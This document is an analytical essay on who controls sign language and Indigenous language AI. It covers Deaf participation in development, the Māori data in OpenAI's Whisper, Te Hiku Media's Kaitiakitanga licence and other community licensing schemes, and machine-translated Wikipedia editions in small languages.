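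Less than four months after the launch, Google extended the feature to more of its own Pixel phones and to some Samsung and Motorola phones. The coverage shows how little control anyone has over a product's reputation once it is on sale. Slator, a translation industry news site, included the phrase "Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication" in the headline of Glenn's (2026) report on the launch. By December, Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones*, was telling readers they could use their phone as an "on-demand ASL interpreter". A hospital receptionist is more likely to have read an article like Schenck's than one like Glenn's.

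*Sign Language AI and SignGemma*, by the Australian Deaf organisation Deaf Connect, describes mixed reactions to an earlier Google model. People asked whether AI would replace interpreters and whether it could follow everyday signing. User studies can show whether it follows everyday signing, but whether it replaces interpreters depends on decisions made by hospitals, courts and employers, not by Google or its committee.

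### What Deaf organisations ask for

The World Federation of the Deaf, the British Deaf Association and the US-based Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology have published guidance on sign language AI. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues draw on this guidance and on work by researchers to propose a set of principles. They want Deaf people to have decision-making roles from the start of a project, rather than only being consulted as users at the end. They say developers should publish a system's limits in sign language as well as in writing, and people harmed by a mistake should be able to complain, obtain redress or opt out. They also want someone to monitor whether the technology leads to cuts in interpreting budgets.

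Their examples of decision-making roles include principal investigators, but also advisory-board members and paid consultants, who do not usually make decisions. A developer could appoint a Deaf adviser, ignore the advice and still claim to have followed the principle. Naming the decisions that need Deaf people's agreement would make the principle clearer.

The European Union of the Deaf found that it could do more as a partner with its own budget and tasks than as an adviser. Drawing on its experience, De Meulder and colleagues also recommend that national Deaf associations learn more about AI, since developers increasingly ask them to judge proposed uses, ethics and quality. An association that cannot tell a working system from a promising demonstration cannot make these judgments well, even when it has a say in decisions.

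In Britain, RNID's *AI and British Sign Language* (2025) announces a project by the charity and partners from across the deaf sector to make sure that developers work ethically and with proper oversight. The project runs under Sciencewise, a programme that organises public dialogue to inform policy. Public dialogue can reach people who would never join a company's committee, but it remains consultation unless the government agrees in advance to act on the result.

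*BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) focuses instead on buyers and proposes a Deaf-led approach to procurement. A Cambridge research centre published the report, and two of the reviewers came from the British Deaf Association. Procurement suits binding control because a buyer can set conditions that a developer has to meet. Suppose a health service let a Deaf-majority oversight body reject any sign language tool the service was about to buy. Without any authority over the company that made an avatar, the body could keep it out of medical consultations but approve it for waiting-room announcements.

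Such a body would have no power over a free app on a doctor's own phone, because the hospital never buys it. The health service would need a separate rule about when staff may use such apps. The health service could also abolish the body when money became tight, so its right to refuse would be safer in law than in an internal policy.

These proposals differ mainly in who gets the power to say no. A Deaf principal investigator can change the research question, a committee can warn about a release, and a purchasing body can protect patients from a bad tool. None of them can replace the others. Many respondents to the survey by Atwell and colleagues worried that few deaf people were leading or contributing to the technology, but even an excellent Deaf-led laboratory would not stop a hospital from misusing its product.

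### Slow, tiring and unproven

Participation takes time. Organizers have to book interpreters, sometimes in several sign languages, and last-minute meetings exclude anyone who needs one. But delay also leaves people without interpreters waiting for whatever help the technology might give. The nine signers who wanted real-time translation have a reason to dislike delay that committee members with good interpreters may not share.

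Some of the delay comes from poor planning, though. De Meulder attended an event for a project to remove barriers for disabled people, and the organisers had made no provision for accessibility. Projects can avoid much of this delay by budgeting for access from the start. Leaving people out can also slow a project down later. One earlier project showed moving stick figures to deaf viewers, who reacted so badly that its researchers were reluctant to show unfinished work in the European projects. They then missed criticism that could have helped them.

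The burden on a small number of people is a more serious problem. When the 13 bids came in, the European Union of the Deaf had one staff member available for project work, and it paid for interpreters at planning meetings itself. Researchers have called this kind of extra work a "deaf tax". Projects also place overlapping demands on communities. EASIER and SignON ran over the same three years, both covered the sign language of the Netherlands, and both began with focus groups on much the same questions. Some of their partners found such exercises repetitive. De Meulder and colleagues warn of "co-creation fatigue", particularly in smaller countries that attract a large share of European research money.

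If every project has to recruit its own Deaf advisers, demand grows with the number of projects, but the number of advisers hardly changes. De Meulder and colleagues accept that involving deaf people in every project is unsustainable, and see Deaf leadership as the better answer. Projects could also share a paid panel that examines several systems, and developers could publish what signers have told them so that others don't have to ask again. New methods may attract people who are tired of focus groups. SignON staged Shakespeare in Irish Sign Language with the help of AI, then held a discussion about the technology. The Deaf Center at Boston University describes a signing version of Battleship that researchers built to collect data.

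More people may be becoming available to take part in sign language AI. In April 2026 the Deaf Center hosted a summit on sign language and AI, centred on Deaf leadership, which drew 220 people from 14 countries. But attending a summit is much less work than serving on an advisory board for three years, and the same few people may do both.

The evidence that participation produces better systems is weak. *ASL STEM Wiki* (2024), which introduces a dataset of science articles in ASL, recommends that anyone using the dataset put Deaf people in leadership roles "with decision-making authority at every step". It cites earlier publications to support its claim that involving Deaf people improves the quality of the work, but does not test the claim. SL2T involved Deaf people and had an excellent score, but it also had more than 100,000 hours of data and Google's computers, so its score does not show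 whether participation helped. SignDPO raised its scores without asking anyone to choose between translations.

A benchmark would not capture some of the most useful results. When SignON's users rejected certain uses, they kept a system that was not ready out of places where its errors could have hurt someone, even though its translations became no more accurate. Honest low ratings from users can be just as valuable. De Meulder and colleagues argue that they can show funders that complete translation apps are premature and that the money would do more good if spent on collecting data.

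Better results are also only one reason to share decisions with signers, who may have a right to a say however well the software scores. That right would not extend to everything. A committee that could block SL2T altogether would be deciding both for a Deaf person who wants to dictate a shopping list in ASL and for a patient whose hospital wants to stop booking interpreters. The patient has the stronger claim to a veto, because only the person dictating the list is free to ignore the tool if she dislikes it.

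## Whether a community has a claim over its language data

If enough people have posted recordings in a language online, a developer can build a system for that language without contacting any of them. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. By OpenAI's count, it trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand.

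The best-known objection is *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, which Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) wrote for the Māori language project Papa Reo. They called a single model for many languages ground-breaking, but asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release the result for anyone to use. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted these questions in a blog entry of the same title.

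### What the 1,381 hours contain

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its data as audio from the internet that came with transcripts, but does not list the sites.

Radford and colleagues used one program to guess the language of each recording and another to guess the language of its transcript. If the two matched, they used the pair to train Whisper to transcribe. If the two differed and the transcript was in English, they used the pair to train Whisper to translate. They discarded the other pairs. An appendix lists the hours for each language.

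| Language | Hours with text in the same language | Hours with English text |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | not listed | 1,381 |
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 |
| Swedish | 2,119 | 1,055 |
| Finnish | 1,066 | 750 |
| Icelandic | 16 | 84 |

So the 1,381 hours are recordings that a program classified as Māori, paired with English text. Some may not be Māori. Whisper translated Welsh much worse than its thousands of hours of data would suggest, and when the team investigated, they found that most of the "Welsh" was English speech with English captions. They do not report a similar check for Māori, but the total looks suspicious because it is larger than the totals for Swedish and Finnish, which have millions of speakers. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, put the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000.

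If much of the audio was really English, OpenAI used less Māori than its critics and the press believed. The three questions would still apply to the audio that was in Māori, and only OpenAI can find out how much of it there was.

Whisper could transcribe some Māori. Its best version made 38.5 errors per 100 words on a test called FLEURS, compared with 4.2 in English. But Duncan and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Papa Reo critique, found serious faults in the Māori part of that test. It appears to have only four speakers, two with poor pronunciation. Speakers also sometimes misread the sentence, so a program that transcribed their words exactly would be scored as making errors.

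### Asking afterwards

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working with Māori to settle how others may use their data, and retraining OpenAI's Whisper without it. Sanchit Gandhi replied that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web and published the models but not the data, so nobody else could retrain them.

As a workaround, he suggested that users set the probability of Whisper's Māori label to zero. Whisper chooses a language label before it transcribes anything, so this would stop it from choosing Māori. Māori speakers would lose a service, but OpenAI would keep everything Whisper had learned from the recordings.

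Keoni Mahelona, one of the Papa Reo critics, answered that they wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and were not asking for access to it. OpenAI could still answer those questions. It could also train a new version without Māori, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The argument for a collective claim

The critics' position is usually called data sovereignty, the claim that a people should decide how others collect, keep and use data about it or made from its language. "Data is like our land and natural resources," the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Land is a powerful comparison in a country that was colonised, but it does not by itself explain why a people should control recordings of its speech. A fuller argument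 goes like this:

1. A people makes its language and keeps it in use, so no single speaker or company is entitled to hand it over.
2. Governments and other outsiders suppressed many of these languages and took cultural material without asking. Outsiders today have a duty not to repeat this.
3. Systems built from a language can harm its speakers, or make money for others at the speakers' expense.
4. When a people has made something, has been wronged over it and stands to lose most from its misuse, that people should decide how others use it.

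Therefore a developer needs the people's agreement, and the fact that individuals put recordings online is not enough.

International law gives such a claim some support. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and their intellectual property over both. Its examples include oral traditions and literatures. An elder's recorded stories fit that description well, and more clearly than a rugby commentary in Māori does. The article does not mention languages as such. Article 13 does, but it is about the right to revive them, use them and pass them on.

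The declaration is not a treaty, so a court cannot simply enforce it against OpenAI. New Zealand and the United States were among the four countries that voted against it, though both later endorsed it. Most signing communities cannot rely on it because they are not Indigenous peoples in the declaration's sense. The UN disability convention entitles deaf people to recognition and support of their linguistic identity, including sign languages, but gives them no control over recordings. Their case for a collective claim is therefore mainly moral.

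### Languages are not property

Anyone may learn Māori, and communities trying to revive their languages usually want more people to use them. If creating a language gave a people ownership of it, the English would be entitled to charge Americans for using English.

A claim over recordings, and over systems built from them, does not require anyone to own the words. The objection that no one can own a language also applies to companies. In 2019 Air New Zealand tried to trademark a logo containing "kia ora", a Māori greeting, and Indigenous leaders were angry that a business was claiming part of the language.

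Still, the objection shows that making a language does not by itself give a community a claim over the language's data. It helps identify who should be asked, but the obligation to ask has to rest on history and the risk of harm. English speakers made English too, but nobody tried to eradicate it in England's schools, and a bad English transcriber does not threaten its future.

### Speakers who want to share

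Duncan and colleagues describe deliberate attempts to eradicate Māori in favour of English, beginning in the late nineteenth century. A company that teaches a machine to understand Māori is doing something very different. Any resemblance is in taking something without asking, but a speaker who posts videos of herself and would be delighted if her phone understood her has had nothing taken. Forbidding her to share her own voice would be a new way of controlling how Māori people use Māori.

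But people who post a video haven't agreed to its use in training, and a speaker who does agree can do so only for herself, even though the finished system affects everyone who uses the language. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster where Duncan and colleagues work, trained its first speech recogniser on nearly 400 hours of labelled recordings. If each recorded an hour, 400 volunteers could supply that much, and they would make up fewer than 1% of highly proficient speakers of Māori.

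A fair compromise would leave speakers free to publish what they like and require developers who combine their recordings to ask the community. A speaker who wants to sell recordings to a company that the community will not deal with would still lose the sale, so the community should be able to point to a likely harm that justifies this loss.

### Open data and scattered speakers

Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or to let them see it. Tribes recognised by the US government can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not beyond them. A community may therefore pay a company for a product built from the speech of the community's own members.

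Defenders of open data reply that it lets anyone build the product, including speakers who live far from home. A Māori family in London can download a public archive more easily than it can visit a tribal one.

Openness also lets speakers find mistakes. Duncan and colleagues could assess the Māori in FLEURS because its makers had published it. They found that a translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, and that the sentences mentioned Māori people only four times, always about their arrival some 800 years ago. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine Whisper's Māori data in this way. But Duncan and colleagues also warn that anyone can copy the mistakes in open data.

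In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) discuss a project started by Mozilla in which volunteers record and check speech in many languages. They value the project but point out that volunteering does not settle who governs the recordings or what others may later do with them.

Open data benefits scattered speakers, but they do not need everyone else to have the data too. A community could give its members access wherever they live, and developers could publish a full description of their data without releasing the recordings. Mahelona asked OpenAI only for such a description.

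### Could restriction speed a language's decline?

Staying out of new technology may endanger a small language. The University of Auckland's *Hey, Siri* (2022) argues that people must use Māori on the web and social media if new generations are to speak it widely. Massey University's *AI speaks English* describes research intended to help prevent language loss as the digital divide widens.

Whisper's results give a rough idea of what withholding data does to accuracy. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in transcription data. In other words, the error rate is roughly proportional to

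1 / (hours of data)^(1/4)

By this estimate, a community that withheld half its recordings would raise the error rate by about 19%, and one that withheld fifteen sixteenths would double it. The estimate comes from comparing different languages, so it may not hold within a single language, and it doesn't account for recording quality.

It is much less clear that a more accurate transcriber keeps a language alive. Whether parents and schools use the language with children probably matters far more. Communities can also keep control and still use the technology. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers across the Inuit homeland in Canada are still building Inuktitut tools and want them to stay in community ownership to defend against malicious uses of AI. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku Media, told Chandran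 that AI tools can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. He also said Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks Māori.

The objection is strongest for a language whose remaining speakers are old, because they may die before anyone records them. But a community can record them now and decide later whether to let anyone publish the recordings or train a model on them.

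### Refusal is different from being left out

A language may be missing from an AI product's language menu because its community refused to have it collected, modelled or released, or because somebody else excluded it. The two cases look the same from the outside.

Cunningham and colleagues note that speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole may find that a voice system does not list their language. These speakers have not refused anything, but a company that never considered them could describe the gap as respect for their data sovereignty. A community has refused only if it received a real offer and someone with a good claim to speak for it turned that offer down.

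Communities can refuse some uses and accept others. In the Lakota archive project that Wright and colleagues describe, the team scanned 1,137 pages of historical manuscripts and trained models to read them. These materials are in the public domain, so copyright would not stop anyone from publishing them. Even so, the team does not identify its specific sources, and it is withholding the page images and full transcriptions apart from a few short examples. It did this out of respect for tribal members who think the general public should not have such materials. The wider archive is for internal tribal use.

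The technology worked despite the restrictions. Training on about 35 pages reduced the share of wrong characters from 17.1% to 3.9%. The team chose models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to send the pages to a company. It also focused on transcription, partly because translating and glossing by hand is useful practice for people learning Lakota.

Secrecy has costs too. Other researchers cannot check the results on the same pages, and a Lakota descendant without tribal access cannot read them.

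### Systems that should sometimes not listen

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which a community would prefer a system not to recognise or record certain speech. The community may want to follow cultural protocol, protect its privacy or resist surveillance. A family might want a voice assistant to recognise requests for the weather but ignore a prayer said in the same room.

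This is hard to build, because a program has to process speech before it can detect that the speech should be excluded. Even among languages it had data for, Whisper's best model identified the language correctly in only 80.3% of test recordings, so a filter that relied on it would make many mistakes. Blocking the Māori label, as Gandhi suggested, could also make Whisper choose another language and produce a garbled transcript of the Māori. Respecting a refusal would require the system to stop transcribing and delete the audio, and for a prayer, turning the microphone off is safer.

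A community's refusal to share its language data can be harmless when the technology is used at home but harmful when it is used in a clinic. If a hospital's telephone line relies on speech recognition, a patient whose language the system doesn't support cannot book an appointment unless a person also answers the phone.

### What silence permits

Māori had spoken up about data sovereignty before Whisper was released, which weakens any claim by developers that nobody objected. According to *Cultural Case Study*, a set of Māori data sovereignty principles appeared in 2018, four years before Whisper. OpenAI may not have known about them, but it could have found them by looking.

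Silence is harder to interpret when a developer has genuinely tried to ask. A small language organisation may have no staff to answer, or may get more requests than it can handle. It would be unreasonable to ban all work until the organisation replies. The developer could go ahead with steps it can undo, such as a private test on a few recordings that it later deletes. It should not publish a model that anyone can copy, because it could not recall the copies if the organisation objected a month later.

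Strictly requiring companies to ask first could also lead them to drop small languages. The 1,381 hours are about 0.2% of Whisper's training data. OpenAI could have left them out with almost no effect on its product, and that would have been cheaper than finding out whom to ask in New Zealand. For the same reason, a small community gains little bargaining power by threatening to refuse.

Leaving a language out of AI tools mostly harms people who cannot switch to another one, such as many deaf signers and elders who speak little English. A bilingual person who campaigns against sharing language data may hardly be affected. A council or association considering refusal should hear from people with the fewest alternatives.

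Exclusion can also lead to more exclusion. Cunningham and colleagues describe how people who distrust a speech system stop using it. Its developers then receive fewer corrections from that group, and the system serves the group even less well.

### When including a language did more harm than leaving it out

Wikipedia's smaller editions suggest that a poor tool is not necessarily better than none. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but people who did not speak it had written nearly all of its Wikipedia, increasingly by pasting in machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took over the edition and began by deleting almost everything. He thought this was the edition's only chance of surviving, according to the original report quoted in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025).

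The problem extends beyond Greenlandic. The MIT Technology Review article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports volunteers' estimates that 40 to 60% of Wikipedia articles in four African languages were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the Inuktitut edition and estimates that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contain text produced this way.

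A learner who finds an encyclopedia empty will look elsewhere, but one who finds a page of bad Greenlandic may trust it, because learners are the readers least able to spot the mistakes. The errors can also get into AI systems. If people have put 10 million words of a language online and machine translators add 15 million, 60% of the text a developer scrapes from the web will be machine-made. In a language with 10 billion words online, the same addition would make up about 0.15%. Models trained on the smaller language will learn the mistakes and help people produce more of them. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist in Tromsø, has warned for years that badly run editions would have this effect.

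Nobody has measured how much this has harmed the languages, as opposed to software for them, and the figures are estimates by volunteers and journalists. Machine translation also does less damage where editors can check it. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted several paid contributors after finding errors in their AI translations. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the Greenlandic edition in two decades, so it had hardly anyone to catch such errors.

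Outsiders can help a small language if they learn it. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction* describes the revival, partly through Wikipedia, of Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland. One of the revival's leading figures is Fabrizio Brecciaroli, an Italian who had never met a Sámi person when he began studying the language. Wehr was an outsider too, and he recognised the bad articles because he had learned Greenlandic.

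The case for closing the Greenlandic edition rested partly on the impression that people in Greenland disliked it. That may well be true, but so few Greenlanders took part that this conclusion, too, was based mostly on their silence.

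## How communities control language data in practice

Staff at Te Hiku Media asked where OpenAI got its Māori recordings, and Te Hiku has had to answer the same question about its own recordings. Te Hiku began as a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five tribes. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the tribes appoint its board. A tribal member who objects to how Te Hiku uses a recording therefore has a representative to complain to.

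### From radio archive to speech recogniser

By the 2010s Te Hiku had thousands of hours of Māori speech in its archive. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started the station's digital work, as Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts. Local tribes also gave permission to put the archive online, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so an archive they had to visit would have been little use to most of them.

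YouTube or Facebook would have hosted the recordings for free, but Te Hiku objected to the terms. People who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to make derivative works from it, and Te Hiku thinks that right may include training a program that Google then sells. Te Hiku instead built its own site, which opened in 2014.

Te Hiku has made some use of large companies. In the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, its technology chief Mahelona (2022) recommended that researchers use paid cloud services, or local machines where practical, and the labelling software he described ran on Amazon's servers. He objects to free platforms, where users give up rights in exchange for storage. He also advised against storing data at universities.

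Te Hiku wanted to show a transcript beside each interview with an elder, but few people knew Māori well enough to write one from the audio. Many more could read a sentence aloud, so Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to record them. This gave it the matching speech and text that a speech recogniser learns from.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media offered $5,000 to whichever community group submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. Te Mihinga Komene, a teacher who recorded 4,000 phrases, said Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian and had told contributors "you still own your audio".

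The first recogniser was 86% accurate, according to the Pulitzer Center, and Cleary gives 92% for a later version. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024), by Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku, reports that errors fell from 27 to 10 per 100 words. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 86% accuracy would normally mean 14 errors per 100 words, but they may come from different tests.

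### Who decides that a model is ready

Because Te Hiku controls its data, it also has people who know the data well. Two or three language specialists read the output of each new version of the recogniser, then meet the engineers to decide whether to release it.

One new version made fewer errors overall but no longer handled a local accent. Native speakers in the far north often say *h* where the spelling has *wh*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which starts with the word for a dance and makes no sense.

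The specialists would not release the model while it made errors with the *wh* spelling. They tolerated another new fault, a confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. Leoni and colleagues suspect that adding 930 hours of English had weakened the link between the *h* sound and the *wh* spelling. They fixed the problem with about 90 hours of recordings from volunteers around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between languages.

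A company that looked only at the error rate would have released the version that failed Te Hiku's own community.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

*Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship, or looking after something on behalf of others without owning it. Te Hiku has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga licence for different tools. In the preamble, which is much the same in each, Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data, so simply opening their own would mainly help others.

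Under the first clauses of Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains guardian of the service, which lets other people's software send in speech and get text back. Whoever submits data remains guardian of that data. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* has the same rule for people who upload recordings to Te Hiku's transcription site.

Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. If the user shares them, Te Hiku Media becomes guardian of the recordings and the scores the app gave them, and promises to use them only in ways that fit the licence's values and help to revive, preserve or promote Māori.

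Applicants who want to use the speech service must have aims that fit Māori customs and values and sign a legally binding agreement, according to Kukutai (2024) in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. Organisations that want the data itself must agree to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers consented to, and pass any benefit back to Māori.

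The agreement for the speech service forbids several uses:

- surveillance and tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles

ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* reports that Te Hiku's licence for outside partners prohibits discrimination and human rights violations.

The transcription site's licence also forbids using it to build Māori datasets or language models. This stops a company from running thousands of hours of radio through the site and training a competing model on the transcripts. But the ban also seems to apply to a tribe that transcribes its own elders. The tribe remains guardian of the recordings, but it would need Te Hiku's permission to use the site to prepare them for training its own speech recogniser.

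Te Hiku calls its licence a "living license" and says it will change the terms as it sees fit. It also holds copyright in the licence text, and others need its approval to use it. A New Zealand government lab has that approval and uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

*Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adapts the licence text for tribes, families and other groups, partly because no single body represents all Māori. These versions let people share data freely with the licence attached, but not sell it or use it commercially. They are looser than Te Hiku's own practice of keeping its data closed and judging each request.

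A company's lawyers might reasonably worry about terms that depend on someone else's customs and that one side can rewrite. Courts interpret broad standards such as "good faith", so vague terms don't necessarily make the licence useless. As of 2022, though, only Te Hiku had used the data licence, and nobody knew how well it would stand up in court.

Guardianship also takes staff time. In Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), the team says it is too small to answer every request about the licence and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

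### CARE and the African licences

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are a widely used statement of what Indigenous data governance should achieve. A community can use them as a standard for judging a project, but its organizers can announce that they follow CARE without giving anyone a right to sue.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets out some of the same aims as legal terms for African datasets. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes it as a response to open licences that ignore differences in power between those who share data and those who use it. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that its licences cannot prevent exploitative reuse once material is open.

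NOODL's terms depend on where the user is. Users in developing countries can use, change and share the data for free, but only within those countries and under the same licence. Users elsewhere owe the dataset's African owners royalties or some other benefit, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre. Providers cannot revoke the free licence once they have granted it.

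According to CIPIT's summary of the definition, users get the free terms only if they are both citizens and residents of a developing country, which is a rough guide to who needs help. A Kenyan student in London would apparently have to offer something in return, while a rich company in Nairobi would not. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, present the simplicity of the terms as an advantage, and a test based on each user's wealth would be harder to run.

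Royalties under the NOODL licence may not reach speakers, because the licence gives rights to the dataset's provider, which may be a university. At a panel reported in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, Omino distinguished the language communities that keep a language alive from the "data communities" that build datasets. She wants communities to have ownership as well as a chance to consent. According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, the licence was first used in 2025 at Maseno University in Kenya, for data in Dholuo. If Maseno earned royalties, it would need a separate agreement to share them with the people whose speech or writing is in the dataset.

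*The Esethu Framework* (2025) puts licence income back into the dataset to fund new recordings. Its first product is a speech collection in isiXhosa, a South African language, and further training on it improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. This shows that the recordings are useful, but the plan will be "self-sustaining" only if enough customers pay for them.

Mozilla has moved in a similar direction. Its Common Voice project collected volunteers' speech that anyone could download and use for any purpose, but in 2021 it began exploring a licence closer to Te Hiku's. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) write in *Vavanagi* that the newer Mozilla Data Collective treats contributors as stewards who govern how others license and use their datasets.

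| Mechanism | Who decides | Who may use the data | Who is paid | How a breach is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | The people the data concerns | Whoever they allow | The people, collectively | No legal force |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku, as guardian | Those whose aims fit Māori values | Benefits return to the source of the data | Contract, or loss of access |
| NOODL | The dataset's provider | Anyone who accepts the terms for their region | The provider, by users outside developing countries | As a breach of licence |
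| Esethu Framework | The language community, in principle | Licensees | Income pays for more data | As a breach of licence |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Each dataset's contributors | Whoever the contributors license | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |

All the legal terms in the last column rely on somebody noticing the breach and being able to afford a lawyer.

### Masakhane and Vavanagi

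Members of Masakhane, a network founded by African researchers, shape technology for their languages by doing the research themselves rather than by restricting who uses the results. They have built translation datasets and tests for more than 30 African languages, with native speakers involved throughout. Anyone can build on this work without asking permission, including students in Lagos and companies that give nothing back.

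Marivate supports stronger community control but warns that it takes time and trust, which slows the growth of datasets. Masakhane's approach may get a first tool working sooner for a language with no data, but a community with a large private archive has more to lose by adopting that approach.

Vavanagi, a much smaller project, is a platform for collecting translations for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Some speakers belong to a WhatsApp group about the language, where members wondered whether AI could speed up a long-running Bible translation. One member with a technical background used AI coding tools to build the platform.

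So far 77 translators have produced 12,124 pairs of English and Hula sentences. They finished the first batch of 2,000 in two weeks and another 1,500 in three days. Villagers do most of the translating for 0.10 kina a sentence, which would put payments for the whole collection at about 1,200 kina. Members in the cities fund the payments, giving between 10 and 100 kina each. The technology cost less than US$20.

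Four reviewers check each translation, and approved 91% on the first attempt. They noticed many words, such as *ketolo* for kettle, borrowed from Tok Pisin, the country's main common language. The collection therefore records how villagers speak now, including changes that some older speakers may regret.

Olewale and colleagues propose five levels of community involvement and place Vavanagi at the highest, because Hula people started it, designed it, run it and control the data. They were rating their own project, but their reasons are specific enough to check. The reviewers, however, are the administrators of the WhatsApp group, which is a recognised role but not necessarily an elected one. The data is stored in Firebase, a Google service, so the community's control depends partly on Google's terms.

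The project has not yet trained a model. It plans to build a translator next, then a speech recogniser. Until both exist, Hula speakers will not know whether controlling the data lets them control a finished tool.

### A voice held for three tribes

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built an artificial voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. They used less than eight hours of recordings of one person, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. The voice made about seven errors per 100 words. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from Katipa's real voice, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although some of the speakers were her relatives.

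Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that he wants tools that speak each dialect, because a single standard Māori loses much of the language's richness (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026). The voice seemed close to public release in February 2026, but in May Keegan was still holding it back while he discussed guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa.

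Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, since her ancestors handed the language down to her. The two views could conflict if she wanted to release the voice and a tribe did not, or if the three tribes disagreed. Waiting leaves learners of the dialect without the voice, but it is sensible. Once anyone can download the voice, anyone can make it say whatever they like, and no later agreement between the tribes would change that.

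### Why signing is harder to protect

A Māori speaker who wants privacy can share a transcript and keep the recording private, but most signers have no everyday script for their language. They have to share video that shows their hands and face, and if they film at home it may also show their children or a letter with their address on it. Signing communities are often small, so other members may recognise a person at once.

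Blurring a signer's face helps hide their identity but also removes grammar that the face expresses. *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets* (Bragg, Koller and colleagues, 2020) combined an online study of signers with a test of recognition software. Signers had privacy concerns about contributing videos, and the results suggested that filters, especially expressive avatars and blurred faces, could affect their willingness to contribute. In some cases, the software recognised signs better when it was trained on a larger amount of filtered video. A filter that makes each video slightly worse may therefore still be worthwhile if it persuades enough people to contribute.

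Reducing the video to moving points, as Google's SL2T does, hides the signer's home but may still reveal who is signing.

Te Hiku's pronunciation app suggests a better starting point for signers. A sign language app could likewise process video on the phone and send nothing unless the user chose to share it. A Deaf association could keep training videos on its own servers and let approved developers run their software there without copying the videos. Their agreement would also have to cover the trained model, which the developers would take with them.

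Deaf associations would find it harder to control their language data than Te Hiku did. Most have no 30-year archive to bargain with and no tribal authority to support them. Many also need their few staff for campaigns about schools and interpreters.

### Companies that never signed

A licence binds people who agree to it or who need the permission it grants. A company that copied Māori recordings from public websites before anyone offered it a licence has not agreed to any terms. The owner of a recording might be able to sue for breach of copyright, depending on the country. But that owner may be a broadcaster or a single speaker, and the wider community would have no claim of its own.

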